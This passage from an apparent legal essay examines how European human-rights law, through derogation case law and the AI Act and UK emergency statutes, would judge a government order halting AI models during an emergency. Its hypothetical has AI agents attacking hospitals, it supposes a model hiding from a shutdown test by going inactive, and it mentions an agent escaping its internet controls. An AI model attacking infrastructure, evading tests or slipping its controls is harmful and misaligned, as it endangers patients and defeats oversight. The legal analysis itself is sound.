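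The government could switch off one model at a time, for six hours each, to see whether the attacks stopped. That could take 60 hours, and the hospitals would be under attack for most of that time. Switching off five models first, then about half of the remaining suspected models in each round, would take at most four rounds, or 24 hours. Switching off all ten at once would take six hours and cause no more than 60 model-hours of interruption, the same total as testing all ten one by one.

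Counting hours in this way understates the burden of the broad order, because people can switch to another chatbot when one is unavailable but not when all ten stop together. Still, if patients are in danger, six hours of inconvenience for everyone may be a smaller interference than two and a half days of attacks and partial shutdowns. A broad but very short order could then be the least restrictive one that works.

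The order could be limited to agents that can act online, since the agents need internet access to attack anything. Phones, scan readers and most chatbots could keep running. The government could then let the halted models restart one at a time. If the attacks resumed when a particular model returned, investigators would have strong evidence that it was responsible. If the attacks continued during the shutdown, the model responsible was probably running on servers outside the government's reach, and there would be little reason to keep the others off.

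The test could give a wrong result if a capable system detected the shutdown and stayed inactive until it ended, or if the attackers paused for an unrelated reason. Judges should not expect certainty after six hours, but they could expect the government to have checked server logs and asked the ten developers for their records before stopping the models. In *Kharitonov* the authorities could have quickly found out whom their block would affect, but did not try. A government that stopped ten models when a telephone call would have identified the one involved would be in a similar position.

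The case law offers some support for starting with a broad order and then narrowing it. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, the judges in *Baş v. Turkey* (2020) accepted that a state facing an emergency would be defenceless if it had to do everything at once, and said that Article 15 must allow "progressive adaptations". The case was about a judge's detention and its safeguards, so it does not establish that a state may halt ten companies to find one. But it suggests that the Court would judge a broad order less severely on the first night than if it were still as broad a week later.

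### Powers that governments already have

The first factor the guide lists for assessing strict necessity is whether ordinary laws would have been sufficient. A government that used a broader power when a narrower one was available would need a good reason.

The most relevant EU powers are in the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider does not comply, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

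This power comes close to an order to stop every copy of one model, at least on the EU market. A member state would have trouble justifying the closure of all its data centres because of one model if the provider was willing to recall it. But the power is poorly suited to an escaped model. A recall cannot reach copies that nobody controls, and a company can pay a fine without switching anything off. The Commission may also want to evaluate the model or talk to the provider first, which takes time. The Act leaves national security to the member states, so it would not prevent a government from acting while hospitals were failing.

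The EU's Digital Services Act might help in a few cases. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT under that law in September 2026. In a crisis, Article 36 lets the Commission require very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce their contribution to a serious threat. This power could help if a chatbot were giving people instructions for sabotage, but it would be of little use against agents that were no longer running on the service.

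The United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, has a much broader law in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 2 allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting health services, communications or supplies of money or energy. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and provide for the confiscation or destruction of property. On their face, these powers are enough to stop a model or close a data centre.

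The Act has its own necessity test. Ministers may make regulations under it only if existing legislation might be too slow or not effective enough, and the regulations must be proportionate to the emergency. Whoever makes the regulations must also declare them compatible with Convention rights, and the regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act. The government did not use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new Act of Parliament.

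Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer whose kill switch proposal the government rejected, argued that ministers have no clear legal power to order the shutdown of an AI model in an emergency, according to El Balad's Arabic news report *لندن ترفض مقترحاً لمنح الدولة صلاحية إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي عند الطوارئ*. He has a point that the power is unclear, since the 2004 Act does not mention AI and nobody has tested it on a data centre. But a government could hardly tell the Strasbourg judges that it had no power at all. The more precise statute he wanted would make a narrow order easier to defend, because the Court objected in the blocking cases to broad powers without clear limits.

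Newer British measures mostly concern investigation and prevention. On 12 October 2026 the government said it would explore stronger protection for hospitals and utilities, and that two of its agencies were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, complained that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", ITPro reported.

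A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith, a critic of the amendment, writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise them if they refused.

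If a power like that let inspectors examine a suspicious model within hours, the government would find it harder to argue that it was necessary to stop ten models. It would also find it harder to justify treating foreign developers differently on the ground that nobody can inspect them. But inspecting a model does not switch it off, so the amendment would not fill the gap that the Commons committee identified.

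Alex Sobel has also introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines this as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible. The bill would also restrict the resources needed to build such systems. If Parliament passed it, judges would assess it mainly as a permanent limit on property and business. It might not cover the model in the hospital example, which could hack persistently without being powerful enough to meet the definition.

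### Voluntary pauses

An order may be unnecessary if the developer has already stopped. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also held back the full release of a model it considered too dangerous for the public.

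OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got past its internet controls. It said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident that it had better safeguards. By singling out tools, OpenAI separated a model's ability to act from its ability to answer questions. A government that wanted to stop a whole chatbot service would have to explain why that separation was not enough.

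These pauses are weaker evidence against the need for an order than they may seem. The company decides what the pause covers and when it ends, and outsiders may have no way to check it. A pause also doesn't stop copies that have escaped or a rival's system with the same problem.

A government could instead make the pause mandatory by ordering the company to stay paused, let inspectors confirm it, and restart only with their agreement. The order would add little burden at first, since the company had already chosen to stop. If the company later complained that even a short halt was an excessive burden, the government could point out that the company had recently imposed one on itself.

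## Duration, safeguards and notification

A government that turns a company's voluntary pause into a binding order must decide how long the order lasts and who can challenge it. The Court has dealt with both questions mostly in detention cases, and two rulings on police custody show that the questions are closely connected.

### Seven days and fourteen days

Police in Northern Ireland arrested Peter Brannigan on 9 January 1989 and held him for just over six and a half days. They questioned him 43 times and did not allow him books, newspapers or a radio. The same month, they held Patrick McBride for a little over four days. A minister, not a judge, extended both men's detention.

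In November 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Brogan and Others* that four days and six hours was too long to hold a terrorism suspect without bringing him before a judge. Britain derogated less than four weeks later so that it could keep the power to hold suspects that long. The Court accepted the derogation by 22 votes to 4 in *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993).

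The British government told the Court that decisions to extend detention often depended on intelligence it could not show a suspect or his lawyer without endangering informers. It feared that judges who approved extensions on secret evidence would look like part of the investigation. Northern Ireland also had few judges, and they were vulnerable to attack.

The government cited figures for 1990 to argue that long detention was needed. Of the 45 people held for more than five days, about 67 percent faced charges, compared with 17 percent of those held for two days or less. The extra days may well have helped police find evidence, although police may also have held the people they suspected most for longest. The figures do not show that a judge would have been unable to approve the extra days.

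The Court gave weight to the protections that detainees still had. They could use habeas corpus to ask a court to release them if their arrest was unlawful. They had an absolute right to a lawyer after 48 hours, and could go to court if police delayed access before then without good reason. They could also let a relative know of their detention and see a doctor. The applicants and several human rights organisations called these safeguards negligible, and said that nobody had ever challenged any of the thousands of extensions in court.

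In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey's derogation did not justify detaining a suspect for so long with so few safeguards. Police arrested Zeki Aksoy in November 1992 on suspicion of helping the PKK and held him for at least fourteen days, under a law that allowed thirty, without letting him see a lawyer, doctor, relative or friend. They stripped him, tied his arms behind his back and hung him by them, which left both arms paralysed for some time. The Court accepted that there was an emergency but not that it required this detention. It called fourteen days exceptionally long and noted that Turkey had given no detailed reasons why involving a judge was impracticable.

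The Court would probably have rejected fourteen days' detention without review by a judge even if Aksoy had seen a lawyer. The two judgments do not settle whether a state could justify such detention for between seven and fourteen days.

The time periods from detention cases do not transfer to a halt order. One reason for bringing a detainee before a judge quickly is that the judge may notice signs of ill-treatment, and a company whose servers are switched off faces no such danger. The harm also builds up differently. A hospital that loses access to its records may suffer most in the first hours, while the developer may not lose many customers until the halt has lasted for weeks. The state would still need to explain why a judge could not act sooner.

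Britain's explanation in *Brannigan* would be less convincing today. Britain withdrew the derogation at issue in that case in 2001, after Parliament had let judges approve extended detention. By 2002 the Special Immigration Appeals Commission was reading secret evidence while special advocates argued against the government.

### The safeguards in *Lawless*

Gerard Lawless spent five months in detention without trial, far longer than Aksoy, and still lost his case. This may be partly because the European Court of Human Rights decided it 35 years before Aksoy's. But the Court also relied on safeguards that Aksoy did not have.

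The Irish government had to report regularly to parliament on how it used the detention power, and the lower house could end the power at any time by a simple resolution. A Detention Commission of an army officer and two judges examined the case of any detainee who asked. If it found no reasonable grounds for holding him, the government had to release him. The ordinary courts could compel the commission to do its work. The Court also considered the government legally bound by its public promise to release anyone who undertook to obey the law.

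In Lawless's case the safeguards worked slowly. The government set up the commission on 16 July 1957, eight days after the detention power came into force, but Lawless did not apply to it until 8 September. The commission adjourned later that month because he had also gone to the High Court, and it did not hear him again until December. He then gave his promise and was released the next day, so the commission never ruled on whether there were grounds to hold him. The Irish Supreme Court had meanwhile held that it had no power to question a minister's opinion that somebody was a danger, and the Strasbourg judges criticised neither that ruling nor the way the commission had worked.

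Each of these safeguards has a fairly natural equivalent in a halt order. Parliament could be able to end the order by a single vote and receive regular reports on which systems were off, which services had failed as a result and whether the attacks had continued. A government with a secure majority would rarely lose such a vote. An order that lapses unless parliament renews it would be a better safeguard, because ministers would have to make the case for it again.

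A panel of two judges and an engineer could hear companies' challenges in place of the Detention Commission. The engineer should not work for a rival developer or for the government body that tested the model. If the panel found no reasonable grounds for the halt, the government would have to lift it.

The undertaking is harder to adapt to AI companies. Lawless could control his own conduct, so his promise was worth something if he was sincere. A company can be sincere and still not control its agents, as OpenAI found in July 2026. The company would therefore have to promise things that inspectors can check, such as running the model without internet access and keeping complete logs. If it met those conditions, the government should let the model run again.

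### Courts that do not really review

A right to go to court is of little use if the judges only confirm that a minister signed the order. After the attempted coup of 2016, Turkey dismissed public employees under emergency decrees. According to its guide, the European Court of Human Rights was prepared in *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020) to accept a simplified procedure for dismissing people who had clearly taken part in the coup attempt. But the derogation could not excuse the Turkish courts, whose judgments showed no sign that they had examined Pişkin's arguments in any depth, even though the decree had not limited what they could review.

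The Court also held in *Pişkin* that if an emergency decree does not clearly exclude judicial review, national courts should read it as allowing enough scrutiny to prevent arbitrary decisions. This would help a company challenge a halt order if the law behind it did not mention appeals. It would also make it harder for a national court to refuse to examine the grounds for the minister's opinion, as an Irish court did in 1957.

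To review a halt order properly, a court would have to ask what evidence connects the model to the attacks, whether that evidence still holds, and whether a milder measure proposed by the company would work. Judges can answer some of these questions without much technical knowledge. For example, if the government says a customer's copy of the model entered a hospital network on 3 March and the company says the copy was offline that day, a judge can compare the dates in the two sets of server logs.

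It is much harder to tell whether the tendency to attack comes from the model's weights, because nobody can find out just by reading them. The court could appoint its own expert to run the model in isolation while both sides watch. If the experts still disagree, the judge could ask what further test would settle the point and how long it would take. The need for that test would be a reason to extend the halt for a week, say, but not indefinitely. A judge who shared Wallace's concern about deference would be reluctant to accept the government expert's view just because the subject is difficult.

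### Evidence the company cannot see

Some of the evidence may have to stay secret. A government might have intercepted messages about who stole a model, or know of a flaw in hospital software that other attackers could exploit. Under British practice, a special advocate would receive this material. In *A. and Others*, the Grand Chamber accepted that arrangement for detainees, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. If the decisive evidence was all secret, it was not enough to give the detainee only general assertions.

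That ruling was about liberty, so a company might be entitled to less. But the state could often tell the company what it most needs to know, namely which version of the model is under suspicion, what that version did and when. The state could still keep the flaw in the hospital software secret.

The limits on special advocates' contact with the people they represent would be a particular problem in AI cases, because the company's own engineers might be best able to explain a strange log entry. The court could give a few of those engineers security clearance, although the government might object if it suspected somebody inside the company.

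A government would find it much harder to defend a rule that hid all technical evidence from every AI company, by analogy with *Ahmet Hüsrev Altan v. Turkey* (2021). In that case, a prosecutor had restricted access to the files on everyone suspected of belonging to one group. He issued the order before Altan's arrest, and the authorities lifted it for Altan while the state of emergency was still in force. According to the guide, the European Court of Human Rights did not regard the order as an appropriate response to the emergency.

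### How necessity changes with time

*A. and Others* confirmed that an emergency can last for years, but a long emergency does not justify keeping every measure until it ends. If copies of a model stay hidden on unknown servers for two years, the danger may last that long, but the reason for stopping a translation agency's copy might disappear within a week, once tests showed that it was harmless.

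In *Baş*, following *Ireland v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights recognised room for "progressive adaptations", which suggests that a government could begin with a quick review on paper and add an oral hearing and an independent expert later. The Court's guide lists any softening of the measures as a factor in judging them, and says that judges normally consider the circumstances both when a state adopted a measure and when it continued to apply it. A government might therefore be excused for stopping the wrong model on the first night, but it would not be excused for keeping the model off after officials had discovered the mistake.

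Turkey detained Baş, a judge, after the 2016 coup attempt, and its courts kept him in custody without a hearing in person. According to Lexploria's summary, the European Court of Human Rights accepted this for the first few months, when the coup attempt had put Turkish courts under great strain. As the emergency became less intense, the Court gave that reason less weight and applied the test more strictly, even though the emergency was not over.

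The ruling does not cover a danger that stays as serious as it was at the start. In *Brannigan*, three human rights organisations argued that a state should have less discretion the more permanent its emergency becomes. The European Court of Human Rights did not adopt that rule, but it included duration among the factors it considers. A halt order might become harder to justify even if the attacks continued, because the government would have had time to investigate. If officials still had not identified which of ten models was responsible after six months, they would have trouble showing that halting all ten was doing any good.

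In *Baş*, the Strasbourg judges also found that Turkish courts had undermined legal certainty by stretching a legal definition. Turkish law gave judges special protection from detention unless they were caught in the act of committing an offence. According to ECHRCaseLaw's *Coup in Turkey. Temporary detention of Judge as suspected terrorist member*, the courts treated suspicion of belonging to a criminal organisation as enough, without evidence of any current criminal act. Similarly, if a law let a minister stop any AI system "that is attacking a computer network", the minister could not safely use it months later against a model that was not attacking anything and was linked to the attacks only by its developer.

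### Telling the Secretary General

Article 15 § 3 sets no deadline for notifying the Secretary General, and the notice can follow the measure. Ireland sent its letter twelve days after the detention power came into force, and the European Court of Human Rights considered this to be without delay. In *Greece v. the United Kingdom* (1958), about British emergency powers in Cyprus, the former Commission found three months too long. In the Greek case, it criticised a four-month delay in reporting certain measures. The limit lies between twelve days and three months, but a court today might well expect faster notice, since a state can now send a letter in minutes.

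The letter should explain the measures and include copies of the legal texts. Lawless complained that Ireland's brief explanation did not mention a public emergency, but the judges thought it contained enough information. The former Commission held that Greece had failed to meet the requirement because it had not supplied copies of all the relevant measures. A government that halted a model should therefore attach the order and any later changes to it. It should also describe its purpose carefully, because *Domenjoud* limits a derogation to measures with a strong link to the purpose the state has notified.

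A government could probably keep a halt order secret for a few days, for example to avoid warning whoever was running hidden copies. But according to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, Article 15 does not apply without an official and public notice of derogation. The government could describe the danger in that notice without revealing which servers officials were watching.

Because a derogating state must still respect its other international obligations, a party to the ICCPR that also derogates from that treaty must notify the United Nations and should officially announce the emergency. After *Akay*, which concerned diplomatic immunity, officials who seize servers would be wise to check whether any of them hold an embassy's files.

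### Where the derogation applies, and past conduct

In *Sakık and Others*, Turkey could not rely on its derogation for detentions in Ankara because the derogation covered only the south-east. A government could easily repeat this mistake when halting an AI system, since the servers may be far from the harm. If hospitals in Scotland were failing and Britain derogated only for Scotland, the notice would not cover an order to a data centre in Slough, near London. The government should name every area where it intends to act, not only the area harmed.

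Article 7 prohibits retrospective punishment, but not measures to prevent harm. Lawless argued that the minister had detained him partly for things he had done before the detention power came into force. The European Court of Human Rights held that the detention was not a punishment, because Ireland had detained him only to stop him from taking part in future activities. A government can therefore halt a model to prevent harm, even if a company trained it before any law on halting existed.

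A halt could begin to look like a punishment if it continued after the danger had passed, or if its length depended on how badly the company had behaved. The government could prosecute someone who kept the model running in defiance of the order, but only for what they did after the order took effect.

### The rules in the United Kingdom

British courts take a derogation into account only once a minister has made an order "designating" it under section 14 of the Human Rights Act 1998; notifying Strasbourg is not enough. The minister can make the order before sending the notice, as happened in 2001. Under section 16, the order lapses after 40 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. If they do, the designation lasts for up to five years, and a further order can extend it for another five.

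These limits apply to the derogation, not the halt. A five-year designation would not make a five-year halt lawful, because the emergency would still have to require a halt that long. Judges can also review the designation, as the House of Lords did in the Belmarsh judgment when it quashed the designation order.

Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would run out much sooner. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. British courts can strike down these regulations, which they cannot do to an Act of Parliament. A company ordered to halt an AI system under the regulations would therefore have a better remedy than the Belmarsh detainees had against the 2001 Act.

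### A possible timetable

Suppose again that agents running on one model are attacking hospitals and the government derogates. The table separates what the law requires from what the cases only suggest.

| Time | Required by law | Inferred from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | A power in national law, and reasonable steps to protect patients from the effects of the shutdown | An order that names the model, gives reasons and an end date, and tells the company how to challenge it; a written record of the evidence |
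| Day 3 | For anyone under arrest on suspicion of an offence, a judge within about four days, unless the derogation validly covers a longer delay | A first hearing for the company, with the main facts about its model |
| Day 12 | Notice to the Secretary General without avoidable delay, with reasons and copies of the legal texts | Sending the notice by now, since the Court accepted twelve days in *Lawless*; restarting copies that tests have cleared |
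| Day 30 | Continuing review of whether the measures are still needed; in Britain, new regulations if the halt depends on the 2004 Act, and approval of the designation order by day 40 | A full hearing with an independent expert, and a ruling that binds the government if the company wins |
| Month 6 | Notice to the Secretary General once the measures have ended | An end to the halt unless recent evidence supports it; ordinary legislation for any long-term restriction |

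The hearing on day 3 is the least certain entry. The Court let Britain hold Brannigan for nearly a week without bringing him before a judge, so a company losing only sales would have little basis for insisting on a hearing within three days. A government that waited until day 10 would probably not lose for that reason alone. An early hearing would still be worthwhile, because the company may be able to show within minutes that officials have stopped the wrong model.
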